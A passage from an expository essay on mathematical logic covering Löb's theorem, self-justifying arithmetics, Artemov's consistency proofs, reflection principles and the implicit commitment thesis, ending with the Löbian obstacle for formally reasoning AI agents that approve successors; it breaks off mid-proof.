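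A critic replied that we still need to know how the agent uses the assumption. If it adds "my logic L is sound" to L as an axiom, it reasons in a new system, L′. It can then accept conclusions it has not seen from anyone who reasons in L, but it cannot do the same for another agent that reasons in L′, because L′ cannot prove L′ sound. If the agent never uses the assumption, it behaves exactly as M did and has to check the assistant's proof line by line. The proposer answered that both agents could keep the assumption out of the proofs they exchange and accept only proofs in L. The critic thought this effectively made the assistant less capable than the agent that employs it.

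The proposal rightly distinguishes *relying* on a system from *believing* it sound. A reasoner relies on a system S when it acts on S's conclusions, and every reasoner relies on something it has not verified. It believes S sound, in the sense that matters for Löb's theorem, when it can use "if S proves φ, then φ" as a premise. A reasoner that only relies on S can accept each conclusion after proving it, and its designer may also have given it a rule for accepting reports. But it needs the premise to conclude today that whatever S proves next year will be true. So the proposal explains why Löb's theorem does not make it irrational to use PA, but the theorem still limits what an agent can prove about others that reason as it does.

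### Logics that drop a provability condition

Löb's proof uses all three conditions, so his theorem may not apply to a reasoner who violates one of them. Ahrenbach applies this idea to the logics that philosophers and game theorists use for knowledge and belief. In these logics, □φ means "the agent believes φ" or "the agent knows φ", and condition 3 means that if the agent believes something, it also believes that it believes it.

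The standard logic of belief has counterparts of all three conditions, plus an axiom that the agent never believes a contradiction. Suppose the agent can also form self-referential sentences, as people can. The axiom implies "if the agent believes 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". The agent believes every theorem of the logic, including this one. By Löb's theorem, it believes 0 = 1, which contradicts the axiom.

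Ahrenbach replaces condition 3 with a weaker axiom, which says that the agent believes φ only if its beliefs don't rule out that it *knows* φ. A small example shows that Löb's theorem then fails. In a logic of this kind, an agent believes whatever holds in all the situations it considers possible. Suppose it considers only one situation possible, in which p is false and the agent does not believe p. In that situation, "if I believe p, then p" is true because its first part is false. So the agent believes this conditional but does not believe p.

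An agent of this sort can believe that its own beliefs are consistent, but it may believe something without believing that it does. Ahrenbach regards this as realistic for people, who are not always aware of what they believe. But we cannot drop condition 3 for a formal system with enough arithmetic. If "believes φ" means "has a proof of φ", the condition holds because one can check a proof by calculation, and the system can show that whenever such a check succeeds, there is a proof that it does. These logics therefore describe a different kind of reasoner and do not show how PA, or a machine that reasons in PA, could trust itself.

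Even for that reasoner, dropping condition 3 does not remove every contradiction. Ahrenbach keeps the axiom that whatever the agent knows is true and the rule that the agent knows every theorem. David Kaplan and Richard Montague showed in 1960 that principles like these lead to a contradiction when a sentence can refer to itself. Their argument, known as the paradox of the knower, uses a sentence k that is equivalent to "the agent does not know k".

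1. Suppose the agent knows k. Then k is true, so the agent does not know k. The supposition contradicts itself, so the agent does not know k.
2. By the equivalence, k follows. So k is a theorem.
3. The agent knows every theorem, so it knows k, which contradicts line 1.

This argument does not use condition 3. Ahrenbach's logics are safe from Löb's theorem, but their account of knowledge is still inconsistent if they allow all the self-referential sentences he wants. The argument does not work for belief, because the agent's beliefs may be false.

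### Willard's arithmetics

The logician Stephen Kleene considered adding to a system the axiom "there is no proof of 0 = 1 from the other axioms together with this one". A system with this axiom proves its own consistency in one line, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent if it has enough arithmetic. Dan Willard looked for systems weak enough to remain consistent with the axiom added. In *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (2011), he calls a system self-justifying if it proves its own consistency and is in fact consistent.

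The systems he found treat multiplication as a relation among three numbers, "x times y is z", and lack the axiom that any two numbers have a product. This matters, roughly, because multiplication lets a short proof reach enormous numbers. Starting with 2 and squaring n times gives a number with about 2ⁿ binary digits, whereas doubling n times gives only about n. Gödel's argument needs numbers large enough to code proofs about other proofs, and without the axiom the system may be unable to prove that such numbers exist.

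Giving up this axiom is not enough on its own. Some of Willard's systems keep the axioms that adding 1 to a number and adding any two numbers always give a result, but they can prove their own consistency only for a restricted form of deduction called semantic tableaux. A tableau proves a sentence by assuming its negation and splitting it into simpler cases until every case contains a contradiction. Unlike ordinary deduction, it has no modus ponens, the rule that leads from φ and "if φ then ψ" to ψ, so a proof cannot use earlier theorems as intermediate steps. Other systems prove their own consistency for ordinary deduction, but they cannot include the axiom that every number has a next one.

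Willard reports theorems that leave little room for improvement. Work by Pavel Pudlák, Robert Solovay and others shows that essentially no consistent system can prove its own consistency for ordinary deduction if it assumes that every number has a next one. Building on earlier results, Willard showed that no natural system can prove its own consistency for semantic tableaux if it also assumes that sums and products always exist. Willard (2020), in *How the Law of Excluded Middle Pertains to the Second Incompleteness Theorem*, finds that adding the law of excluded middle to the logical axioms fundamentally changes the meaning of the self-justifying axiom. With "φ or not φ" as an axiom, a tableau can split into cases on any φ, which brings back the lemmas that the restriction was meant to exclude.

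These systems can prove all of PA's Π1 theorems, expressed in the language of three-place relations. They are exceptions to the claim that no consistent system can prove its own consistency, because they lack the arithmetic or the rules that Gödel's theorem requires. But their self-proofs give a doubter no grounds for belief. The proof cites an axiom that Kleene's inconsistent systems also have, and Willard has to establish from outside which systems remain consistent when it is added. He values the axiom for a different reason: he finds it hard to imagine how people could motivate themselves to think without some presumption that their thinking is consistent, and he compares the axiom to an instinctive faith of this kind. The axiom thus models a reasoner that relies on its own consistency and can state that it does.

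A reasoner can also conclude less from a system's proof of its own tableau consistency than from an ordinary consistency proof. The earlier argument for trusting Π1 theorems derived a contradiction from a proof that n has a property and a proof that n lacks it. With semantic tableaux, both proofs may exist even though no tableau proof of 0 = 1 combines them. So the axiom that no tableau proof of 0 = 1 exists is not enough by itself to show that the system's Π1 theorems are true.

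Pudlák limited the claim in another way, by restricting it to a range of numbers. Almost every system with finitely many axioms can define a range that contains 0 and the successor of each number in it, and can prove that no number in this range codes a tableau proof of a contradiction from the system's axioms. The range contains every particular number we could name, but the system may be unable to prove that it contains all numbers. A consistent system that contains Q cannot prove even this limited claim for ordinary deduction.

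### Artemov's proof, one derivation at a time

Artemov keeps all of PA's arithmetic and logic but changes the statement to be proved. His proof, which dates back to *The Provability of Consistency* (2019), uses a verified program that handles each derivation separately instead of proving Con(PA). In *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024), Artemov contrasts "for every derivation there is a proof that it contains no contradiction" with "there is a proof that no derivation contains a contradiction". Gödel's theorem rules out only the second.

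Löb's theorem has a similar gap. It prevents PA from proving "if *some* number codes a proof of φ, then φ", unless PA proves φ, but PA still proves this conditional for each specific number, such as "if 5,017 codes a proof of φ, then φ". If 5,017 does code a proof of φ, then PA proves φ, and the conditional follows. If it does not, PA can prove that by calculation, and the conditional again follows. Artemov calls this explicit reflection and uses it to recover each statement in the series from the output of his program.

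Artemov gives an example that makes the approach look natural. The system U contains the axioms of PA, then Con(PA), then the statement that PA + Con(PA) is consistent, and so on forever. Any derivation in U is finite, so it uses only axioms from some finite stage, and the next stage has an axiom stating that this stage is consistent. Therefore the derivation does not end in 0 = 1. This argument covers every derivation in U and uses only axioms of U, although U does not prove Con(U). In 2021 the computer scientist Moshe Vardi asked Artemov what was wrong with the argument, and Artemov answered that nothing was.

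PA cannot combine the separate proofs into a single proof of Con(PA). Artemov uses a lemma of Gadsby's to locate the difficulty. If all the proofs that the program outputs used the same finite set of PA's axioms, PA could prove that whatever follows from that set is true, and so could prove Con(PA). By Gödel's theorem, there is no such set. Artemov's program has to use stronger and stronger induction axioms as the formulas in the derivations become more complicated. If we gave PA a rule for passing from a verified program of this kind to "for every n", it would prove Con(PA) at once and become a stronger system. Artemov leaves the rule out, so his method adds no theorems to PA.

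However, PA cannot prove PA + Con(PA) consistent in this sense, as Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire independently noticed. By Gadsby's criterion, S can prove W consistent in this sense exactly when S proves "if S is consistent, so is W". PA would therefore have to prove that if PA is consistent, so is PA + Con(PA). Then PA + Con(PA) would prove its own consistency in the ordinary sense, and so be inconsistent.

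By contrast, a system that applies the method to itself always succeeds. Artemov shows this directly for every extension of PA in the language of arithmetic. These include PA + ¬Con(PA) as well as inconsistent systems, so success doesn't show that a system is sound or even consistent.

Artemov answers by requiring a genuine informal argument, one that must fail if the system is inconsistent. Formalising the argument shows only that it uses no assumptions from outside the system. The evidence therefore comes from the informal argument, and Artemov grants that its value depends on how much we already trust the system. He has shown that someone who trusts PA needs no further principles to argue that each derivation is free of contradiction.

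Artemov also claims that his result removes a supposed logical barrier to theorem provers and AI systems that verify themselves. It does so for derivations that the machine can inspect. Weaver's machine M could always check those, and explicit reflection confirms that it may believe what they prove. But when the assistant reports only that it has proved A, M knows that some number codes a proof without knowing which. M would then need the general statement about all proofs, and Artemov's argument doesn't change how Löb's theorem applies to that statement.

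## How can a reasoner come to rely on a stronger system?

Someone who accepts only PA may want to use ZFC, which proves more about the numbers and often has much shorter proofs. Ideally, they would first prove in PA that ZFC is consistent, but no such proof exists unless PA is inconsistent. The same is true for any system W and any stronger system S.

### Why W cannot prove a stronger system consistent

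Suppose S contains all the axioms of W. A contradiction in W is also a contradiction in S, and W can prove this, because the proof only has to verify that W's axioms are among S's. So W proves "if S is consistent, so is W". If W also proved Con(S), it would prove Con(W), and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it would be inconsistent. The argument works even when S has no greater consistency strength than W. For example, if PA is consistent, it cannot prove Con(PA + ¬Con(PA)).

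Some stronger systems, such as the theory in which Gentzen proved PA consistent, do not extend W. If W proved Con(S) for such a system S, then W and S would prove each other consistent, which two consistent systems cannot do. According to *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, mathematical systems can prove only weaker systems sound. A reasoner who works with probabilities might learn to trust S from experience, but that trust would not come from a proof in W.

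A system is not stronger just because it is about larger infinities. Friedman's example in the mailing-list thread *Hilbert's program and RCF* is elementary algebra and geometry, formalised as the theory of real closed fields. It has axioms for adding, multiplying and comparing real numbers, which outnumber the natural numbers. Yet PRA, which is only about natural numbers, proves it consistent. No formula of the theory defines the whole numbers among the reals, so the theory cannot reproduce arithmetic, and Gödel's theorem does not apply to it.

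### Letting S search while W checks

A reasoner does not have to trust S if they use it only to find proofs in W, which they can then check. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime by multiplying 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287. Anyone can check the multiplication without knowing how he found the factors. Similarly, a reasoner who accepts PA can let an assistant use ZFC, or guesswork, to look for a proof in PA, and then check the proof themselves. In some proof software, an elaborate program searches for proofs and a small one checks them.

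Checking gives the reasoner only theorems that W can already prove, so it cannot give them Con(W). If S is sound for Σ1 sentences, all its Σ1 theorems are true, so W can prove each of them by calculation. The only obstacle is that the calculation may be far too long for anyone to carry out.

Gödel pointed out in 1936 how long proofs can get. Using self-reference, we can construct a sentence that amounts to "PA has no proof of this sentence with fewer than a googolplex symbols", where a googolplex is a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros.

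1. Suppose PA had a proof that short. The sentence would be false, and PA could refute it by checking the proof, so PA would be inconsistent.
2. So if PA is consistent, the sentence is true. There are only finitely many strings with fewer than a googolplex symbols, and PA can prove the sentence by going through them all. But since the sentence is true, every proof of it in PA has at least a googolplex symbols.
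3. PA + Con(PA) can reproduce step 1 and use its extra axiom to conclude that there is no short proof. This takes few enough symbols to write down.

Friedman found examples that do not refer to proofs. One concerns trees, which are finite diagrams that branch out from a root. Roughly, one tree embeds in another if the larger tree contains the branching pattern of the smaller. Friedman's statement is that for some n, every sequence of n trees in which the kth tree has at most k + 10 points contains a tree that embeds in a later one. This is a Σ1 sentence, because there are only finitely many sequences to check for any given n. It has a short proof in second-order arithmetic, a theory of numbers and sets of numbers. PA proves it too, but the number of symbols in its shortest PA proof is at least a tower of a thousand 2s, each the exponent of the one below.

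In general, no computable function limits the extra length. Suppose S extends W and proves a sentence ψ that W does not. Then for every computable function f, some theorem of W has a proof of some length n in S but no proof of length f(n) or less in W. Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski later showed why. Assume that some increasing f did set a limit, and take any sentence φ. S can prove "ψ or φ" by first proving ψ, and we can calculate the length of that proof. If W also proves "ψ or φ", it has a proof within a length we can calculate using f, so we can find out whether W proves it by searching up to that length. But W proves "ψ or φ" exactly when W + ¬ψ proves φ. So we could decide what W + ¬ψ proves, and no program can do this for a consistent system that contains Q.

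A reasoner who insists on checking everything in W must therefore do without some theorems that W proves, and cannot predict how much longer a proof in S will become when moved to W.

### Using S where it is conservative over W

A reasoner can also look for a proof in W that S is conservative over W for some class of sentences. Given a proof in S of a sentence φ in that class, they can prove in W that W proves φ. By Löb's theorem, this is not yet a proof of φ. Someone who accepts W will probably accept φ on this basis, but a machine like Weaver's M, which acts only on what it has proved, needs a proof of φ itself. Many conservation proofs supply one, because they contain a procedure that converts proofs in S into proofs in W.

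The best-known case is the system WKL₀, which *Partial Realizations of Hilbert's Program* (Simpson, 1988) uses to recover part of what Hilbert wanted. WKL₀ is about numbers and sets of numbers, uses classical logic and extends PRA. Its distinctive axiom is weak König's lemma, which can be explained with a maze where every junction offers at most a left and a right turn. If the maze contains routes of every finite length, then by the lemma it also contains an endless route. You can follow one by always taking a turn that leads to infinitely many further junctions. There is always such a turn, but in general no program can compute which one it is, so this is just the kind of reasoning about infinity that Hilbert's critics rejected.

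Friedman proved that WKL₀ is nevertheless conservative over PRA for Π2 sentences. If WKL₀ proves "for every x there is a y such that R(x, y)", where R is checkable, then PRA can define a function f and prove R(x, f(x)). The function is primitive recursive, which means a program can compute it using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start. Friedman's proof compares the structures that satisfy the two systems. Wilfried Sieg later gave a procedure that converts WKL₀ proofs of such sentences into PRA proofs, and PRA can prove that the procedure works. Someone who accepts only PRA can therefore use WKL₀ to prove Π2 sentences without believing that the endless routes exist.

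WKL₀ covers a good deal of ordinary mathematics. Simpson's list includes these theorems:

- A continuous function on a closed, bounded rectangle has a maximum.
- Systems of ordinary differential equations have solutions over a short interval, under the usual conditions.
- Every countable field has an algebraic closure, a larger field in which all polynomial equations have solutions.

For example, mathematicians study the primes using contour integration, a technique from the calculus of complex numbers. WKL₀ can formalise this technique, so PRA proves every Π2 theorem about numbers that one can prove with it. Simpson and his student Brown also announced a larger system that proves further theorems about infinite-dimensional spaces, and PRA proves that this system too is conservative for Π2 sentences. Simpson counts these results as partial successes for Hilbert's programme, but he excludes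 Gentzen's proof because he does not regard Gentzen's ordinals as finitary.

The conversion removes the need to trust WKL₀, but it can make proofs much longer. Aleksandar Ignjatović showed in 1990 that, for any fixed number of repeated exponentials applied to the length of the original proof, some of the resulting proofs in PRA must be longer than that.

A more basic limit of conservation is that it never leads to a stronger system. Con(W) is a Π1 sentence, so if S is conservative over W for Π1 sentences and proves Con(W), then W also proves Con(W) and is therefore inconsistent. If W can prove the conservation result, it can also prove that S is consistent if W is. This is because 0 = 1 counts as a Π1 sentence, so W proves that if S proves 0 = 1, then W does too. PRA proves this about WKL₀, so WKL₀ has many theorems that PRA lacks but no greater consistency strength. In *Hilbert's program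 and RCF*, Friedman quotes Simpson's view that Hilbert's real aim may have been consistency relative to PRA together with conservation, rather than a consistency proof within PRA. Gödel's theorem also rules out this aim for mathematics as a whole, but not for WKL₀.

Someone who accepts only PRA cannot justify using the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem by proving that it is conservative, because adding the theorem to RCA₀ yields all of PA, which proves PRA consistent.

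### Adding consistency statements as axioms

To reach a stronger system, the reasoner has to accept something that W does not prove. The most modest choice is Con(W), and their grounds for it would be whatever convinced them of W. They can then repeat the step. Turing studied the resulting sequence of systems in 1939. Starting from PA, it runs as follows:

- Stage 0 is PA, and each later finite stage adds the statement that the stage before it is consistent.
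- Stage ω has the axioms of all the finite stages.
- Stage ω + 1 adds the statement that stage ω is consistent, and the sequence continues in this way through larger ordinals.

If W has a false theorem, the error can surface several steps later. Assume that PA is sound, and let U be PA + ¬Con(PA + Con(PA)). Then U is consistent, and so is U + Con(U). Because U contains PA, U + Con(U) proves that PA is consistent, so it contains PA + Con(PA). The consistency of U + Con(U) therefore implies the consistency of PA + Con(PA), which contradicts an axiom of U. A reasoner who starts from U can add Con(U) and remain consistent, but contradicts themselves if they then add Con(U + Con(U)).

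Soundness for Σ1 sentences is enough to prevent this. If W is sound for Σ1 sentences, then W + Con(W) proves no new ones, so it is sound for them too. The same argument applies to every later finite stage. Stage ω is also sound for Σ1 sentences, since any proof in it uses axioms from only finitely many stages. A reasoner who believes that PA is sound for Σ1 sentences therefore has reason to believe that all these stages are consistent.

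Turing proved that for every true Π1 sentence φ there is a version of the sequence that proves φ by stage ω + 1. Walsh (2021), in *On the Hierarchy of Natural Theories*, explains why this doesn't let us settle Goldbach's conjecture, if it is true, simply by continuing to trust PA. The consistency statement for stage ω needs a description of infinitely many axioms, and φ can be encoded in that description.

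A simplified version of the trick needs only one step. Let φ be "every number has P". Consider a system described as PA plus the axiom "n = n" for each number n that has P, and "n ≠ n" for each number n that lacks it. If φ is true, the extra axioms are trivial and the system is just PA. PA also proves that if any number lacked P, the system described in this way would be inconsistent, so the statement that it is consistent implies φ. Before accepting that statement, the reasoner needs to know that the description adds no false axioms to PA, which requires already knowing φ. Turing wrote that his theorem "as usual is of no value", since a proof obtained in this way assumes what it is meant to prove.

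In 1962 Solomon Feferman replaced the consistency statements with uniform reflection, which adds, for each formula φ, the statement "for every x, if the previous stage proves φ(x), then φ(x)". He showed that for every true sentence of arithmetic, some version of this sequence proves it at a stage well below ε0. His proof also uses Turing's trick. Some ways of continuing the sequence yield every arithmetical truth, but Walsh notes that picking out such a way is harder than picking out the arithmetical truths themselves.

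With straightforward descriptions, the sequence gives less but is more informative. Walsh describes Lev Beklemishev's method, which measures a system by how many consistency statements must be added to EA⁺, a weak system of arithmetic, to obtain the system's Π1 theorems. PA has the value ε0, and PA + Con(PA) has the value ε0·2. Someone who accepted EA⁺ and was willing to keep adding consistency statements through all the ordinals below ε0 would obtain all of PA's Π1 theorems.

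Nobody has precisely defined a straightforward description or a natural system. Still, Walsh reports that the systems mathematicians have developed for their own sake all fall into a single order of consistency strength, even though logicians can construct artificial systems that don't. Various extensions of ZFC contradict one another about infinite sets, but the natural ones known so far do not contradict one another about arithmetic, so a reasoner choosing among them has not yet had to choose between conflicting claims about numbers. This consistency is only weak evidence that their arithmetical theorems are true, because mathematicians with similar training selected all of them.

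### How much uniform reflection adds

Uniform reflection is a much larger step than it looks. EA, or elementary arithmetic, is a system weaker than EA⁺ that has addition, multiplication and exponentiation but little induction. Nicolai and Piazza (2019), in *The Implicit Commitment for Arithmetical Theories and Its Semantic Core*, recall that adding uniform reflection for EA yields every induction axiom of PA. The argument is short:

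1. Take any formula φ and any number n. EA proves "if 0 has φ, and φ always passes from a number to the next, then n has φ", by starting from 0 and taking n steps.
2. EA can prove that there is such a proof for every n.
3. By uniform reflection, the statement in step 1 therefore holds for every n. This is the induction axiom for φ.

Uniform reflection for PA yields induction up to ε0. PA proves induction up to each smaller ordinal separately. It can also prove that all these proofs exist, and reflection then combines their conclusions into one statement. A reasoner who accepts uniform reflection for PA therefore obtains everything Gentzen needed for his consistency proof, and no longer needs that proof to believe Con(PA). Walsh (2020), in *Reflection Principles and Ordinal Analysis*, suggests that the main value of Gentzen's proof is that it explains why PA is consistent, whether or not it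 convinces anyone that PA is consistent.

### Does accepting W commit anyone to Con(W)?

Feferman thought that reflection principles generate larger systems "whose acceptability is implicit in acceptance of the starting theory", as Nicolai and Piazza quote him. The philosopher Walter Dean named this idea the implicit commitment thesis. In his formulation, anyone who accepts a system's axioms is thereby committed to further statements that the axioms do not settle. The thesis is appealing because it would be odd to believe all the axioms of PA but have no opinion on whether they contradict one another.

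The usual argument appeals to truth. If you accept the axioms, you should accept that they are true, and since the rules lead only from truths to truths, all the theorems are true. Brauer (2022), in *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis*, objects that the new conclusions then follow from W together with a theory of truth, so the commitment is no longer implicit in W. He instead offers an argument based on certainty. You are mathematically certain of a claim, in his sense, when there are no mathematical grounds for doubting it. Suppose you are certain of W's axioms but have grounds for doubting "if W proves φ, then φ". Then there must be a plausible situation in which W proves φ but φ is false. One of the axioms would also be false in that situation, which your certainty about the axioms rules out.

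Brauer's argument depends on what "W proves φ" means. The formula "PA proves 0 = 1" holds in some non-standard structures that satisfy PA's axioms. To exclude these structures, the reasoner has to understand a proof as an ordinary finite object, and PA's axioms do not capture that understanding. So the argument does not conflict with Gödel's theorem, but it does not help a reasoner who has only the axioms.

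If Brauer is right, nobody can be mathematically certain that a list of the mathematically certain axioms is complete. Suppose a program could list axioms from which all and only the certain statements follow, and you were certain of this. You would then also be certain that the axioms are consistent. But they don't prove their own consistency, so they would leave out something certain.

Dean's objection is that some people have good reasons for accepting a system which do not support anything beyond it. He calls such a system epistemically stable. Colclough (2024) points out that the thesis and epistemic stability are incompatible, since one says that accepting a system always brings further commitments and the other that it sometimes need not. The debate has concentrated on three positions:

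- A finitist of Tait's kind accepts exactly what PRA proves. Uniform reflection would commit them to all of PA's induction axioms. Even a small part of these allows one to define the Ackermann function, which is computable but grows faster than any primitive recursive function.
- Daniel Isaacson holds that PA captures just those truths that we can see from our grasp of the natural numbers, or derive from other such truths. To see that Con(PA) is true, we also need the concepts of proof and consistency, so he does not count it as purely arithmetical.
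- Edward Nelson doubted even that exponentiation always gives a result. Nicolai and Piazza add his case to Dean's two, since he would not want to accept a principle that goes beyond the weak systems he trusted.

Brauer replies that Tait's finitist never accepts PRA as a whole. The finitist can accept each particular axiom, but would need the general concept of a function to see that all of them are acceptable, and Tait says the finitist lacks that concept. Brauer's thesis applies only to someone who accepts a system under a description they recognise. This reply is fair to Tait, but in making it Brauer concedes that a person can accept every theorem of PRA without being committed to its consistency. Such a person could still benefit from WKL₀, because Sieg's procedure turns each proof into a particular PRA proof, whose axioms they can examine one at a time.

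Brauer concedes more to Isaacson. He grants that a creature might understand numbers well enough to accept PA and still have no general concept of proof, so he restricts the thesis to creatures that have this concept, which humans can learn. This seems right, and it shows that the commitment comes from both W and an understanding of proof. The restricted thesis also provides less than Feferman's sequence does, because Brauer defends only the local reflection principles, one for each sentence, and remains neutral about the uniform version. The argument that turned EA into PA needs a statement about every n at once, so it does not work with local reflection.

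Nicolai and Piazza look for a commitment that even the people in Dean's examples can accept. They add to W a predicate "is true", with axioms such as "'A and B' is true exactly when A is true and B is true", and the statement that W's axioms are true. They call this the semantic core of the commitment and hold that everyone who accepts W should accept it, whatever their reasons for accepting W. The core proves no new sentences of arithmetic, so it doesn't force a finitist or a follower of Isaacson beyond the system they accept. It also doesn't include the induction needed to prove that all of W's theorems are true, which is induction on the length of proofs for a statement containing "true". Whether to add this induction, or a reflection principle, depends on why the person accepted W.

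Someone who thinks of the natural numbers as the structure for which induction holds has a reason to accept a system stronger than PA. Brauer mentions an argument by Martin Fischer that this conception justifies uniform reflection. Such a person accepts PA's induction axioms because they think induction works for every meaningful property of numbers, which would include properties PA cannot express, such as being the code of a true sentence.

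In *A theory of implicit commitment*, Łełyk and Nicolai ask which general principles would force the commitment. *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* gives two that seem almost too weak to dispute. Under invariance, if a weak system of arithmetic can verify that a fast program turns every proof in W into a proof of the same theorem in V, then every commitment of W is a commitment of V. Under reflection, in their sense, if the weak system verifies that φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on are all axioms of W, then anyone who accepts W is committed to "for every n, φ(n)".

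Together these principles yield uniform reflection. For each particular p and n, W proves "if p codes a proof of φ(n), then φ(n)", which Artemov calls explicit reflection. We can therefore add all these statements to W's axioms without adding any theorems. By the reflection principle, anyone who accepts the longer list of axioms is committed to the general statement that for all p and n, if p codes a proof of φ(n), then φ(n). By invariance, so is anyone who accepts W. The two principles yield nothing beyond uniform reflection for W, but we can apply them again to W plus uniform reflection and so continue Feferman's sequence.

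Neither principle has this effect alone. Invariance holds if the commitments of a system are just its theorems, and the reflection principle adds no new arithmetical theorems to PA with its usual axioms. Together, they amount to the step that Artemov's method omits, from a verified series of proofs to a statement about all numbers. A defender of Isaacson's view can reject invariance. They accept PA's usual axioms because they grasp the numbers, but they accept the longer list because they know each item on it has a proof in PA. The two lists have the same theorems, but a person must already have the concept of proof to accept the longer one.

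In *On Reflection* (2021), Leon Horsten makes the weaker claim that reflecting on a theory one accepts can give one a warranted belief in its consistency without justifying that belief. Brauer connects this view with entitlement, the idea that someone engaged in an inquiry has a default right to believe what the inquiry presupposes. Inquiry in W presupposes that W is consistent. This default right covers theories that are less than certain, but it gives an outsider little reason to trust W, because people who work in an inconsistent system have the same right until someone finds the contradiction.

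Brauer doubts that his argument extends to uncertain theories. If justified belief in W always justified belief in each of W's theorems, nobody could have been justified in believing an inconsistent theory. Yet Gottlob Frege arguably had good reasons to believe the axioms in which Bertrand Russell found a contradiction.

A reasoner with degrees of belief can avoid this difficulty by believing that the axioms are true. Suppose their credence that all the axioms of PA are true of the natural numbers is 0.95. If the axioms are true, then PA is consistent, so Con(PA) is true, and so is every consistency statement added at a later finite stage. Their credence that all these stages are consistent should therefore be at least 0.95, however many stages we add. A credence of 0.95 only in the *consistency* of PA would set no such minimum, even for PA + Con(PA), because a consistent system can become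 inconsistent when we add its own consistency statement.

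## What happens to trust along a chain of successors?

A person can move up from PA to a stronger system because they have reasons for believing PA's axioms that the axioms do not express. An agent that acts only on formal proofs has no such reasons, and when it builds another agent, it usually has to move down to a weaker system. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff set out this problem in their 2013 manuscript on AI systems that rewrite their own code.

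### The agent model

Suppose an agent reasons in a formal system T and has a goal G. It takes an action b only after finding a proof in T of "if I do b, then G". Otherwise, it takes a harmless default action, such as doing nothing. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, divide a similar agent into a part that suggests an action with a proof and a part that checks the proof. The first part can be clever and unreliable, because the agent ignores any suggestion whose proof fails the check.

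One possible action is to build a successor, which follows the same rule but reasons in a system T′. The parent could try to work out what the successor will do in every situation, but a successor whose every move the parent can predict is hardly cleverer than the parent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore want the parent to approve the successor without knowing which actions it will take. They call this the Vingean principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge. The parent can reason as follows:

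1. The successor will do b only if T′ proves "if b, then G". The parent can prove this by inspecting the successor's code.
2. If T′ proves "if b, then G", then it is true that if b, then G.
3. So whatever the successor does will serve the goal.

The parent can prove step 2 if T trusts T′ for a class of sentences that includes "if b, then G".

If T′ is the same system as T, then by Löb's theorem T proves step 2 for a particular action b only if it already proves "if b, then G". To approve a copy of itself by this argument, the parent would have to prove that *every* action open to the copy serves the goal, in which case the copy could choose among them at random. This problem is called the Löbian obstacle, and it affects even an agent that keeps its own code. Fallenstein and Soares treat the agent's future self as part of the world, so keeping the same code is also a choice of successor.

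Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a design for a program that rewrites itself whenever it proves that the rewrite would be an improvement. Fallenstein and Soares argue that it runs into the Löbian obstacle and a second difficulty. The machine cannot prove its own system consistent, so it cannot rule out that, if it stays as it is, it will later find a contradiction and use it to "prove" that it should take the best possible action. It therefore cannot prove that any rewrite would do strictly better than staying the same.

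### A chain that starts three steps above PA

The parent can avoid the obstacle by giving its successor a weaker system. Let level 0 be PA, and let each higher level add uniform reflection for the level below it. An agent at level 3 can prove that the theorems of level 2 are true, so it can approve a successor at level 2. That agent can approve one at level 1, which can approve one that reasons in PA. Fallenstein and Soares describe the same chain built on ZFC, where an agent that starts at level 7 can rewrite itself seven times.

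The agent in PA cannot approve another agent that uses all of PA, but it still has some options:

- PA can prove the soundness of any part of itself whose induction axioms cover only formulas with a limited number of quantifier levels. The agent can therefore approve a successor limited to, say, 100 levels, which can approve one limited to 99, and so on.
- It can build a device with a fixed set of actions, such as a thermostat, if it can prove in PA that each action is harmless.
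- It can use an assistant that reasons in any system, if the assistant only sends it proofs in PA to check.

Each step down the chain loses theorems. One example comes from a game in which a player cuts heads off a branching hydra, which grows more and more new ones after each cut. The hydra always dies eventually, whatever rule the player follows. PA can prove this for hydras of any particular height, but not for all heights at once. Level 1 can prove it for all heights, because uniform reflection turns PA's separate proofs into one general statement. The last agent in the chain therefore cannot rely on a theorem that its parent could prove.

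Starting the chain at a higher level delays its end but doesn't prevent it. Let level ω contain the axioms of all the finite levels. An agent at level ω has to choose a finite level for its successor. If it chooses the millionth, the chain reaches PA after at most a million more steps. A chain that starts at any larger ordinal also ends because, as in Gentzen's consistency proof, a descending sequence of ordinals must end.

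### Can the chain be endless?

The levels run out because they are built up from PA. Suppose instead that we define a sequence from the other direction, so that T₀ trusts T₁, T₁ trusts T₂, and there is no last system. The simplest attempt is to let each Tₙ be PA + Con(Tₙ₊₁). This looks circular, since each system refers to the next and no system comes last. But Stiennon, in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*, writes up a proof that such a definition determines the theorems of every system in the sequence. Unfortunately, all of these systems are inconsistent:

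1. Suppose PA proves that every Tₙ is inconsistent.
2. Each Tₙ contains PA, so it proves that Tₙ₊₁ is inconsistent. It also has the axiom Con(Tₙ₊₁), so it is inconsistent itself.
3. PA can reproduce this argument. It therefore proves "if PA proves that every Tₙ is inconsistent, then every Tₙ is inconsistent".
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that every Tₙ is inconsistent, and since PA is sound, this is true.

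The argument assumes that PA can prove the general statement "every Tₙ proves Con(Tₙ₊₁)". If every system in an endless sequence is consistent and proves Con(Tₙ₊₁) for the next one, PA cannot prove that general statement.

Fallenstein, describing work with Paul Christiano, achieves this by attaching a condition to the axiom:

Tₙ = PA + "if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Con(Tₙ₊₁)"

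Assume that ZFC is consistent. PA can prove by calculation that 17 does not code a contradiction in ZFC, so T₁₇ proves Con(T₁₈). The same holds for every other number. But PA cannot prove that *no* number codes a contradiction in ZFC, so it cannot prove that the conditions always hold, which the argument above requires.

Fallenstein's proof that all these systems are sound combines several facts from earlier sections:

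1. Suppose ZFC were inconsistent, and let n be the smallest number that codes a contradiction in it. The condition in the extra axiom of Tₙ would then be false, so the axiom would add nothing and Tₙ would have the same theorems as PA. The system before it, Tₙ₋₁, would be equivalent to PA + Con(PA), and so on back to T₀, which would be equivalent to stage n of Turing's sequence. ZFC proves that all these stages are consistent.
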